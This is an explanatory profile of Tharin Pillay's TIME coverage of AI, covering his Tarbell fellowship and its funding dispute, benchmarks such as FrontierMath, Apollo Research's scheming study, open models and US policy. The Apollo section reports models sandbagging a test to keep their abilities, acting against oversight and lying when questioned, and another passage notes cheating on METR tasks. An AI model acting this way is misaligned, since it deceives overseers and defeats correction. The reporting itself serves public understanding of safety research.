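# Tharin Pillay's TIME reporting on AI risk, governance and safety research

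## Who Tharin Pillay is and what he has written for TIME

Tharin Pillay is a journalist who covers artificial intelligence for TIME as an editorial fellow, a fixed-term position. The Tarbell Fellowship, which trains early-career journalists to cover AI and pays for their time in a newsroom, supports him. His author page, TIME's *Tharin Pillay*, describes him as interested in "how AI and other digital technologies are changing us". Its two-sentence biography doesn't mention his education or earlier jobs. In September 2026 the page listed 46 articles and, separately, 100 "collections", which probably include his short entries for the magazine's annual lists.

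Two terms come up throughout his work. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Geoffrey Irving of Britain's AI Safety Institute described it to Pillay's colleague Billy Perrigo as "making the machines do what we want" in TIME's *Geoffrey Irving* (2024). An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction.

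Pillay's earliest dated byline is from 5 September 2024, when TIME published the second edition of the TIME100 AI, its list of influential people in the field. TIME disclosed in the credits that he and another reporter, Harry Booth, had joined the magazine as Tarbell fellows, but gave no starting date. Tarbell's programme for that year ran from March 2024 to March 2025, so he most likely arrived between the spring and late summer of 2024.

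### The Tarbell Fellowship

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, runs the fellowship. Semafor's media editor, Tani (2025), dates the centre's launch to 2022 in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. During the year-long fellowship, fellows study how AI works and how governments might regulate it, then spend nine months reporting from a host newsroom while Tarbell pays them. Tarbell's call for the round that fits Pillay's arrival, *Tarbell Fellowship 2024*, offered between $35,000 and $50,000, depending on where fellows lived and their personal circumstances, and promised to match them with outlets.

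The terms have since become more generous. According to *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants* (Roush, 2026), fellows in the 2026 round take a ten-week course and attend a weeklong summit in the San Francisco Bay Area. Early-career fellows receive $60,000 to $80,000, and senior fellows, who have five or more years in journalism or AI, receive $90,000 to $110,000. *Tarbell Fellowship 2025* also offered a possible extension of the placement to as long as 24 months. Such an extension may be why TIME still described Pillay as Tarbell-supported two years after his first byline, though neither TIME nor Tarbell has published the terms of his placement.

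Most of the early money came from Open Philanthropy, which manages the fortunes of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. In a note on one early grant, the foundation recommended $575,000 for Training for Good, to support the fellowship and the organisation's general costs. Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good*, an aggregator's copy of the grant record, dates the grant to September 2023 and lists a larger sum, $999,000, which reflects an update in February 2025. The foundation classified the grant as growing the community of people who work on "global catastrophic risk reduction", not as support for journalism.

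Other donors have similar interests. Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI and has outside experts grade AI companies on safety. It also lists individuals and family foundations, including the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund each gave between $100,000 and $1 million.

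### The dispute over the money

These donations led to a public dispute in late 2025. A Tarbell fellow at NBC News had reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was making legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. According to Tani, OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had funded the reporting, because the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, was also a Tarbell donor. NBC added a disclosure to the article. OpenAI declined to comment to Semafor.

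Around the same time, the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, reviewed what the 2025 fellows had published. It found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects, and argued that many of their angles suited effective altruism, a movement to which Tarbell's main donors have ties. Many effective altruists regard advanced AI as a possible threat to human survival. *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, published in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, made a harsher version of the charge, describing a "Billionaire-Backed AI Fear Factory".

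The review is weak evidence of bias. The Examiner did not compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat, so we can't tell whether they wrote about risk more than others would have. Its list of suspect topics includes deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models and the energy use of data centres, and the last two are hardly central concerns of the movement. The Examiner also acknowledged that host outlets fact-checked the fellows' stories as usual, and that some of the stories were positive about AI.

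Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that a "strict firewall" separates the funding from the fellows' output and that Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments or angles. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media also said that the fellows answer to editors at those outlets. Naina Bajekal, the communications director of Coefficient Giving and previously executive editor of TIME, said that the foundation has no part in coverage decisions.

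Even if all of this is true, it doesn't answer the stronger criticism, which is about selection. A donor who never sees a draft can still affect coverage by funding one kind of reporter. Tarbell's own recruiting gives this criticism some support. Tarbell says on its website, as quoted by the Washington Examiner, that it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". Yet in *Tarbell Fellowship 2025* it said that its ideal applicants "are concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence", and it recommended journalism as a neglected career for people who want to reduce those risks. A year later, in *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, it asked instead for people "thinking deeply about the implications" of the technology. The 2024 round, which was probably Pillay's, had sought people with a deep understanding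 of AI and the potential to become exceptional journalists, which is much closer to the website's standard.

Tani credits Tarbell fellows with newsworthy scoops, some critical of both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, but thinks editors "may want to think twice" about reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. His employer had taken on a fellow earlier in 2025 and ended the agreement within weeks, before publishing any of the fellow's work.

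By Tani's count, TIME has had four Tarbell fellows. Neither Tani nor the Examiner faults any article by Pillay, but the Examiner reviewed the 2025 cohort, and Pillay seems to have been a fellow before then. TIME has been fairly open about the arrangement, though not consistently. In the credits to its 2024 list, it named Open Philanthropy as the fellowship's primary funder and said it was editorially independent of both. This disclosure was especially relevant because Cari Tuna, then Open Philanthropy's president, was on the list. Her profile is bylined "TIME Staff". Pillay's author page mentions the Tarbell Fellowship but not its donors.

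### The TIME100 AI profiles

To compile the 2024 list, TIME (2024) explained, its editors and correspondents interviewed their sources and consulted people from the previous year's edition. Ninety-one of the names were new. Pillay wrote at least nine of the entries. In TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2024* (2024) his byline stands on the profiles of:

- Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind
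- C.C. Wei, who runs the chipmaker TSMC
- Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril
- Andrej Karpathy, founder of Eureka Labs
- Andrew Yao, a dean at Tsinghua University
- Albert Gu, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon
- Piotr Dabkowski of the voice company ElevenLabs
- Zack Dvey-Aharon of the medical firm AEYE Health

These are mostly company heads and technical researchers. Booth and Perrigo wrote the profiles of people best known for work on AI safety or ethics, such as Jan Leike, Chris Olah and Amanda Askell.

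The ninth entry is the exception, and it bears directly on risk. In TIME's *Elizabeth Kelly* (2024), Pillay interviewed the first head of the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023 to test advanced AI systems. Kelly, a lawyer, had been a lead drafter of President Biden's executive order on AI. In his friendly introduction, Pillay calls the institute's vision "ambitious" and describes its staff as being on the front lines, but his questions are less friendly.

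Pillay began by asking what "AI safety" means. Kelly defined it broadly, including present harms, such as losses of privacy and the damage done by synthetic content, as well as risks to national security and public safety. She said the risks would change as the technology did. He then asked whether she thought safety and innovation were in tension. "I really don't," she answered, arguing that safety leads to trust, trust to adoption, and adoption to innovation.

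That chain may hold for an industry over the long run, but it doesn't help when a test finds something dangerous in a model and the company that built it would fall behind competitors by waiting. The published interview, which TIME condensed, includes no follow-up on this. Irving, who directed research at the UK institute, gave a less comfortable opinion in Perrigo's profile of him for the same list. He had worked at both Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and he told TIME that even labs that want to put safety ahead of economic pressure cannot easily do so.

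Pillay also raised press reports of mould, leaks and pests at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that houses Kelly's institute, and asked whether she had what she needed. She said that she "absolutely" did, and pointed to a consortium of 280 members from companies, universities and civil society. Two questions later, with the election two months away, Pillay asked what a Trump presidency would mean for the institute. Kelly called the science of AI safety "a fundamentally bipartisan issue" and quoted senators who had told her that the institute's $10 million should have been $100 million. She also cited a pending bill, supported by both parties, that would have established the institute in law. She did not say what would happen if a new administration disagreed.

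### The articles, 2024 to 2026

Outside the lists, Pillay mostly wrote short news reports and explainers in his first months at TIME, covering what AI systems could do and how anyone could tell. TIME's *Artificial Intelligence* section page has two from late 2024. The first, in November, reported the research organisation Epoch AI's finding that open models, which anyone can download, were about a year behind the best closed ones. The second, on Christmas Eve, was about the shortage of tests hard enough for new models. That December he also reported on deception by AI systems, and he was covering company safety practices and government policy as well. The section page also lists his undated piece on how Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was thinking about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

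By the autumn of 2025, he was covering different subjects. The table combines the two reports dated 2024 with the fifteen newest articles on his author page.

| Date | Article |
| --- | --- |
| 5 Nov 2024 | *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking* |
| 24 Dec 2024 | *As AI Models Advance, Tests Race to Catch Up* |
| 23 Oct 2025 | *At TIME100 Impact Dinner, Leaders Discuss AI and the Future of Fashion* |
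| 28 Oct 2025 | *A New Bill Would Prohibit Minors from Using AI Chatbots* |
| 4 Nov 2025 | *Inside the AI Village Where Bots Collaborate—and Compete* |
| 7 Nov 2025 | *What Happens When Your Favorite Chatbot Dies?* |
| 9 Dec 2025 | *Teaching AI to See—and Shape—Reality* |
| 11 Dec 2025 | *CEO of the Year Neal Mohan Discusses YouTube's Cultural Dominance* |
| 28 Dec 2025 | *4 of the Strangest AI Moments in 2025* |
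| 13 Jan 2026 | *Why the World's Best AIs Are Bad at Pokémon* |
| 22 Jan 2026 | *Why Experts Can't Agree on Whether AI Has a Mind* |
| 3 Feb 2026 | *What Is Moltbook, the AI-Only Social Network Going Viral?* |
| 19 Feb 2026 | *The Unregulated Rise of Emotionally Intelligent AI* |
| 27 Feb 2026 | *What Happens When AI Agents Work in Teams* |
| 12 Mar 2026 | *Why AI Systems Develop Personalities* |
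| 4 May 2026 | *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?* |
| 15 Jun 2026 | *AI Doesn't Feel. So Why Does It Have Something Like Emotions?* |

Only one of the fifteen, the October 2025 report on the GUARD Act, is clearly about legislation. Most of the others concern agents, people's attachments to chatbots, or whether an AI system has anything like a mind. The piece on dying chatbots ran in *In the Loop*, TIME's AI newsletter. Several of the rest are explainers that use a curiosity, such as a social network for AI agents or a chatbot stuck in a 1990s video game, to introduce a research question. This work is much closer to the interest in how technology is "changing us" than the 2024 reports were.

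Some of the assignments also bear on the funding dispute. A dinner about a collaboration between Ralph Lauren and Microsoft and an event with the head of YouTube are ordinary work for a junior member of a magazine's staff, and a donor worried about catastrophe would seem to gain little from either. These assignments fit the newsrooms' claim that editors, not Tarbell, decide what fellows do, but they don't settle the point about selection.

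His author page lists fewer articles after February 2026, with one each in March, May and June. The last, published on 15 June, is about emotions in AI systems. In September 2026, TIME still listed him as an editorial fellow.

Meanwhile, the magazine had reorganised its AI coverage. In a memo that TIME (2026) published on 31 August, the editor in chief, Sam Jacobs, and the executive editor, Alex Altman, announced that *In the Loop* would relaunch and later go out five days a week. They introduced two new senior correspondents, Naomi Nix in Washington and Manisha Ganguly in London. Booth, who had come through the same fellowship as Pillay, became a staff writer and was to move to San Francisco in January 2027. They also named Perrigo and Andrew Chow as the existing correspondents on the beat, Dayana Sarkisova as the senior editor in charge of it, and Charlie Campbell as a contributor from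 Asia. The memo does not mention Pillay, but it dealt with appointments and permanent staff and could easily have left out a fellow on a fixed term, so the omission is not evidence that he has left.

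## Tests of AI systems and research on deception

An evaluation, or eval, is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare systems. Pillay (2024) covered both at length in *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up*, published on Christmas Eve, which TIME also lists as *As AI Models Advance, Tests Race to Catch Up*. The article starts from the fact that developers often don't know at first what their newest systems can do. They test them to find out, but by late 2024 many of the tests had become too easy.

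### Why benchmarks wear out

A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems all score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Pillay argues that this happens faster than it used to. Fei-Fei Li and her team set up the ImageNet challenge, an image-recognition contest, in 2010, and AI systems took five years to surpass humans on it. GLUE, a set of language tasks such as deciding whether two sentences are equivalent, came out in 2018 and lasted a year. Its harder replacement, SuperGLUE, lasted at most two years. MMLU has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law, medicine and philosophy. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 88% on it in May 2024, and its successor, o1, scored 92.3%.

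The trend is real but less regular than these examples suggest. Pillay named GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from 2023, as one of the few recent benchmarks that models had not yet saturated. Models took more than two years to saturate it, longer than they took with GLUE or SuperGLUE. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) credits it with "remarkable staying power" but describes it as saturated by May 2026.

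Marius Hobbhahn, whom Pillay quotes more than anyone else on the difficulty of testing AI systems, says that designing a good eval is "astonishingly hard". Hobbhahn directs Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The answer keys for large question sets contain some errors, so a perfect score is often impossible, and better models gain little once scores are near the top. Answers can also leak into a model's training data, which lets the model reproduce them without solving the problems. A developer may train its model for the test, or the model may earn points in ways that don't reflect what the test was meant to measure. More tightly controlled tests also tend to resemble the real world less.

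Leaked test answers complicate Pillay's main argument because they also make benchmarks saturate. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) attributes saturation both to better models and to training data that probably contains many of the test sets. A rising score doesn't show how much each contributed.

### FrontierMath

Pillay gives his fullest description of a benchmark to FrontierMath, which Epoch AI built with more than 60 mathematicians to avoid these problems. It had about 300 original questions. A quarter were at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, half needed graduate training, and the hardest quarter were at the edge of current research and might take even a leading expert days. Many answers were 30-digit numbers, which ruled out guessing, and Epoch published only a few sample questions. In November 2024 the available models solved 2%. A month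 later OpenAI announced that o3, its next model, had scored 25.2%.

Pillay doesn't mention that OpenAI had measured this score itself, or that it had paid for the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 problems and had access to the solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the partnership. It did so around the time of the o3 announcement, a few days before Pillay's article, but didn't explain who owned the problems and could see them until January 2025. By then Fortune (2025) was writing of "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". Many of the mathematicians hadn't known of OpenAI's role. The technology site The Decoder reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, admitted mistakes and said OpenAI had agreed verbally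 not to train on the problems.

Pillay could have mentioned the funding, but probably not that the company with the record score could see the problems. The omission matters because he presents Epoch's secrecy as the protection against leaked answers, and that secrecy kept out the public but not the company.

There is little sign that this access inflated OpenAI's later results. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, on the main set, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions Epoch had held back. On Tier 4, a later set of research-level problems, the figures were 25% and 55%. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the held-back sets are so small that a modest advantage could go undetected. The tests also revealed an unexpected kind of leak. The model solved one problem that no earlier system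 had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work.

The 25.2% was also a poor guide to the product that OpenAI released. Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, cited the discrepancy as a reason to examine benchmark claims closely. OpenAI had indicated the reason in December, when its research chief, Mark Chen, said that the score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", or a great deal of computing power on each question, according to a report carried by BusinessGhana. Pillay left out this qualification, so the rise from 2% looks steeper than it was for publicly available models. Gaps this large seem to be unusual, at least on GPQA, where Epoch found that most developers' reported scores were close to its own measurements.

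Besiroglu's estimate of the benchmark's quality has held up less well. He told Pillay that around 10% of the problems had incorrect solutions and that Epoch was trying to halve the figure. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch released a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which addressed errors in 42%. That share isn't directly comparable with Besiroglu's, because it also covers Tier 4 and some of the errors may have been less serious than a wrong answer. Still, if most of the fatal flags were right, even a perfect mathematician would have scored only about two-thirds. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* gives the record before the correction as 50%, which was therefore much closer to the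 highest achievable score than it looked.

Epoch has since built a benchmark whose solutions could not leak, because none existed. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. With one attempt and up to $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four models solved none.

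By 29 October, however, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The 3% figure was a fair measure of what a model could do alone on a fixed budget, but it understated what AI could do when a company was willing to spend more.

### The other new benchmarks

Humanity's Last Exam, a project of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, was still in preparation when Pillay wrote about it. Its organisers collected questions from academics and others and kept only those that no existing model could answer. Scale AI's director of research, Summer Yue, told him that it would have 20 to 50 times as many questions as FrontierMath, or roughly 6,000 to 15,000. The final version had 2,500 questions, about eight times as many as FrontierMath.

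The exam appeared in early 2025, as planned. o1 scored 8% and GPT-4o 2.7%, but the selection rule more or less guaranteed low scores at the start. Riemer and Peter (2026) report in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* that the best model had reached 38.3% a year later. They argue that developers were in effect cramming, and that the rise showed only that models had become better at this kind of question. This is a reasonable warning about a single exam, but it is harder to defend as a general account of AI progress now that, as Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge, AI has solved famous open problems that no one could have crammed for.

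ARC-AGI, created by the researcher François Chollet, tests reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles. A model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then applies the rule to a new grid. Most people find this fairly easy. Pillay quotes Chollet calling o3's high score a "genuine breakthrough". But the version of o3 that OpenAI released did significantly worse than the preview and scored under 3% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on the third version, ARC-AGI-3, when the foundation that runs the benchmark tested the model in one particular configuration.

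RE-Bench, built by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, comes closest to measuring a danger directly. It compares AI agents with human engineers on seven machine-learning tasks. Agents did best when they had between half an hour and two hours. After that, METR's Hjalmar Wijk told Pillay, they tended to get "stuck in a rut" because they made early mistakes and struggled to adjust. They beat the best humans in the study on one task, making code run faster on specialised hardware. Wijk expected METR to need a harder test eventually.

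METR soon introduced a different measure, the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon at first doubled roughly every seven months, according to an estimate that METR (2026) restated in January. A later METR fit put the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress was still rapid and becoming harder to measure.

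Models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. METR had models design new evaluations, but its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Cheating also inflates some long-task results. Metavert cites a METR finding that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours in an earlier version of the test were illegitimate.

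Pillay himself warned that models that excelled at RE-Bench might be able to improve themselves and so weaken human control over them. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times for the speedup. Pillay's concern was well placed, although people still run the research.

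### Who should do the testing

In late 2024 no law required companies to let outsiders test their leading models, and the American and British AI safety institutes tested them only by agreement. Hobbhahn told Pillay that compulsory outside testing was "basically a no-brainer". He argued that companies benefit from finding fewer problems when they test their own models, and pointed to finance, where outside audits are mandatory. He also objected to philanthropists paying for tests of products that make other people rich, and thought the companies should eventually bear the whole cost. He expected outside testing to become normal even without a law, because it would help companies show that they had taken care and so reduce their liability.

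Hobbhahn runs an organisation that does this kind of testing, so he has an interest in the outcome. His argument may still be right, but Pillay quotes no one who disagrees with it. A company might have objected that outside testers can leak secrets or delay a release, or that no one yet knows which tests a law should require. Pillay concludes that evals are "underfunded" relative to their importance as early warnings.

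Besiroglu estimated that running an eval could cost between $1,000 and $10,000 per model. Hobbhahn said companies sometimes covered that, but not the far larger cost of developing the test. Running costs have grown as tasks have become longer. A single model's attempt at FrontierMath Erdős can cost up to $300 for each of 68 problems, or $20,400 in total.

Anthropic voluntarily gave evaluators access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that it could publish its main conclusions about risk and say where Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. A legal duty to submit to testing, which Hobbhahn wanted, wouldn't change this unless the law also settled what testers may publish.

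### Apollo's study of deception

Earlier that December, Pillay had reported on one of Apollo's own evaluations in *New Tests Reveal AI's Capacity for Deception*, which TIME published after Apollo released the study on 5 December 2024. The study examined scheming, in which an AI system hides its real abilities or aims from people to pursue a goal.

Apollo tested whether models can scheme, not how likely they are to do it. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, a talk about the research, Meinke (2025) explained that a scheming model must have a goal, understand that its developers don't share the goal and are watching, and infer that it should therefore deceive them. Apollo supplied the goal and the information, then observed whether the models made the inference. The results therefore can't show how often a model would acquire a hidden goal in ordinary use. Pillay says early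 on that Apollo was testing capability, and he quotes Hobbhahn's statement that Apollo did not claim that the scenarios were realistic.

The clearest result concerned sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. Researchers gave models the goal of advancing mathematical research and told them to do their best on a simple maths test. The models then came across a document saying that their developers would remove their mathematical abilities if they scored above 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99% when it had reason to do well and 34% when it had reason to fail. It also underperformed when researchers hadn't given it that goal. Apollo suggested that training had given the model a deeper aim of being helpful, which required keeping its abilities.

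In other scenarios, a minority of runs included actions against human oversight. When researchers questioned the models about these actions, o1 admitted them only about a fifth of the time, whereas Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B each did so more than four times in five. Meinke gives a slightly worse figure for o1, with continued deception in more than 85% of cases, but he draws the same contrast with the other two models. These percentages apply only to runs in which a model had already misbehaved, so they don't measure how often the models lie in general.

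Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, told Pillay that the results were the closest he had seen to "a smoking gun". Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, was more cautious. He said results like these are "often fairly fragile" because small changes in wording can shift them. In his experience, they are often wrong by 50% but not usually by 90%. Taken literally, a 50% error would still leave a gap of more than 30 points in the sandbagging test, down from 65. Meinke called o1's persistence in lying "fairly robust". Shlegeris's warning matters more for the small percentages, such as the roughly 1% of cases in which some models deceived without a prompt telling them that only the goal mattered.

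Shlegeris also thought it reasonably likely that people would be unable to tell whether powerful AI systems were scheming against them. Including him makes Pillay's article stronger, because Russell's alarm and Apollo's caveats alone would have given readers no independent view of how far to trust the numbers.

Apollo's researchers could often see deception in a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. This did little to reassure Russell, because systems in real use would produce too much reasoning for people to read. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could also deliberately underperform when researchers suppressed its written reasoning. OpenAI, which checked o1's reasoning for deception but hid it from users, acknowledged that such reasoning might not be fully readable or faithful.

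Researchers have since used AI to review the large volume of reasoning that models produce. When METR examined GPT-5 before its release in 2025, an automated review of the model's reasoning helped persuade the evaluators that it was probably not sandbagging, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). That conclusion still depends on the reasoning being honest, which OpenAI had left open. The same review caught many cases of a kind of cheating that requires no hidden long-term goal. This cheating is closer to the gaming that Hobbhahn described in the evaluations article, and it appeared in ordinary capability tests rather than in scenarios like Apollo's.

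In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, including deception, in an automated assessment. This is mildly encouraging, but the result comes from the model's developer, and a low average is weak evidence of what a model would do when it had a strong reason to deceive. It is clearer that models can scheme, which was Apollo's original question. They could in 2024, and nothing in the later results suggests that they have lost the ability.

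### Pokémon

In *Why the World's Best AIs Are Bad at Pokémon*, published in January 2026, Pillay wrote about a test that nobody had designed for AI. Unlike an exam, the children's video game requires the player to explore, remember what happened hours earlier, notice when a plan is failing and keep a distant goal in view through thousands of small decisions. The evaluations article had already quoted Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, on this weakness. He wrote that models could solve hard problems that were neatly laid out for them but struggled with long sequences of work that a person would find easy.

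The headline was fair at the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, playing Pokémon Red on a public livestream, took 29,000 steps to reach an office building and then spent about 50,000 inside it, largely because it kept ignoring a key card on the floor. Still, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had completed Pokémon Blue in May 2025 with a more elaborate harness, the software that connects a model to the game and can supply maps and other aids.

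The headline was true of the best AI systems for less than half a year. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, helped by better vision and some new tools. A month later, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had completed a related game, Pokémon FireRed, using only images of the screen.

These victories are not clear evidence of learning, because models have read the many Pokémon walkthroughs on the internet. The blogger qingze, in *The Brave Wanderer*, noticed that Fable 5 wrote down the name of an item 141 turns before the game had shown it. A game that the model doesn't already know is a better test. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), three leading models, not including Fable 5, played the obscure card-based game Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times and could take notes. Their scores did not improve with practice and stayed far below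 the expert benchmark of 20 out of 21, which came from a single experienced player. Detailed strategic advice added only two to three and a half points, although Epoch later found that a more specific guide helped more.

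## Company safety practices and government policy

At least four of Pillay's TIME articles are mainly about policy. He wrote two alone: a November 2024 report on open models, and an October 2025 report on the GUARD Act, a Senate bill to keep minors away from AI companions. He wrote *What Donald Trump’s Win Means For AI* with Harry Booth three days after the 2024 election, and an article on visas for skilled workers with Andrew Chow in September 2025.

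### Open models

The developer of a closed model can cut off a customer who misuses it, but nobody can recall an open model after its release, and people can alter it and use it for almost any purpose. Pillay's TIME article described Epoch AI's attempt to measure how far open models lagged behind closed ones.

Epoch's researchers analysed hundreds of notable models released since 2018. They compared the best open and closed models by benchmark scores and by the computing power used to train them, which has historically been a good guide to ability. They estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about one year. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4.

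A dangerous ability will usually appear first in a closed model, so the lag gives governments and companies some time to study it before anyone can download something similar. Elizabeth Seger of Demos, a British think tank, told Pillay that if the lag grew, regulators could worry less about open models and concentrate on closed ones, which are easier to regulate. If it shrank, they would have to decide whether and how to regulate open development, which has no central body for them to regulate.

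Pillay gives space to supporters of open models. Seger argued that open communities bring in people from more parts of the world and learn to do more with less money, and that nearly all the AI in India's public services builds on open models. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts many of these models, said that society needs an open version of any model that becomes basic infrastructure. His example was the image generator Stable Diffusion 2, whose training data outsiders could search for bias and copyright violations, which they could not do with OpenAI's DALL-E.

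Pillay himself describes the dangers of open models, including their use to produce child sexual abuse material. He also cites a Reuters report, then a week old, that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an old Llama model. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but he points out that such terms are hard to enforce once people have the model. He also questions Meta's description of Llama as "open source", since the company doesn't publish its training data or training code. Meta replied that the term has no single definition. No one in the article argues for restricting open models.

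The headline's suggestion that the gap might be shrinking depended largely on Llama 4, which Pillay expected Meta to release openly. Meta did so in April 2025, but the model disappointed many developers. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba did more to close the gap, though Pillay had given Alibaba one sentence.

Epoch AI later estimated the average lag at three months, and has since estimated four months for the period from January 2026. These figures come from an index that combines many benchmarks, so they aren't strictly comparable with the one-year estimate. They may also be too low, because open models seem to do relatively worse on tests with private questions. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities alone, as of October 2026.

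Even the longest of these estimates is well under a year. Later that October, Epoch reported that GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did so for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Regulators therefore face the harder of Seger's two cases.

### What Trump's win meant for AI

In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute was doing some of the work of studying closed AI models, under voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump's election victory put the institute's future in doubt. Booth and Pillay (2024) asked policy researchers what Trump would do about the institute and the rest of President Biden's AI policy.

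The safest prediction was that Trump would repeal Biden's executive order on AI, as he had promised, and he did so on his first day in office. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said he would be surprised by restrictions on open models, and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged such models. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University, thought Trump might roll back regulations to speed up the building of data centres. Ball later joined the White House and helped write the plan, which called for such rollbacks.

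Researchers disagreed about how Republicans viewed the US AI Safety Institute. Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute said that Trump's side "almost certainly" saw it as an obstacle to innovation. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, said most Republicans supported it as part of American leadership in AI. Each was partly right. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, whom Pillay had interviewed the previous September, left in February 2025, and Congress had not passed the bills to establish the institute in law. In June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre kept the voluntary agreements and the testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and was also assigned to oppose foreign regulations that the administration considered burdensome to American companies. Britain had already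 renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute.

Predictions about chip exports to China were less accurate. McBride expected Trump to want to look tougher than Biden, and Singer thought it "quite likely" that the White House would double down on export controls. In April 2025 the administration first blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but that summer it allowed them in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25% share. Hammond had told Booth and Pillay that people misread Trump as a China hawk and that his approach was "transactional". As evidence, the article cited Trump's 2018 decision to lift restrictions on the Chinese company ZTE in exchange for a $1.3 billion fine, which was a good precedent for the later chip deals.

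No one in the article foresaw how the government would act in 2026. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. In October the legal publication Lawfare described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system. Booth and Pillay had discussed export controls only as a measure against China, and Trump's return mostly in terms of how much regulation would survive. Hammond came closest, saying that a Trump order might keep or even expand the national-security parts of Biden's.

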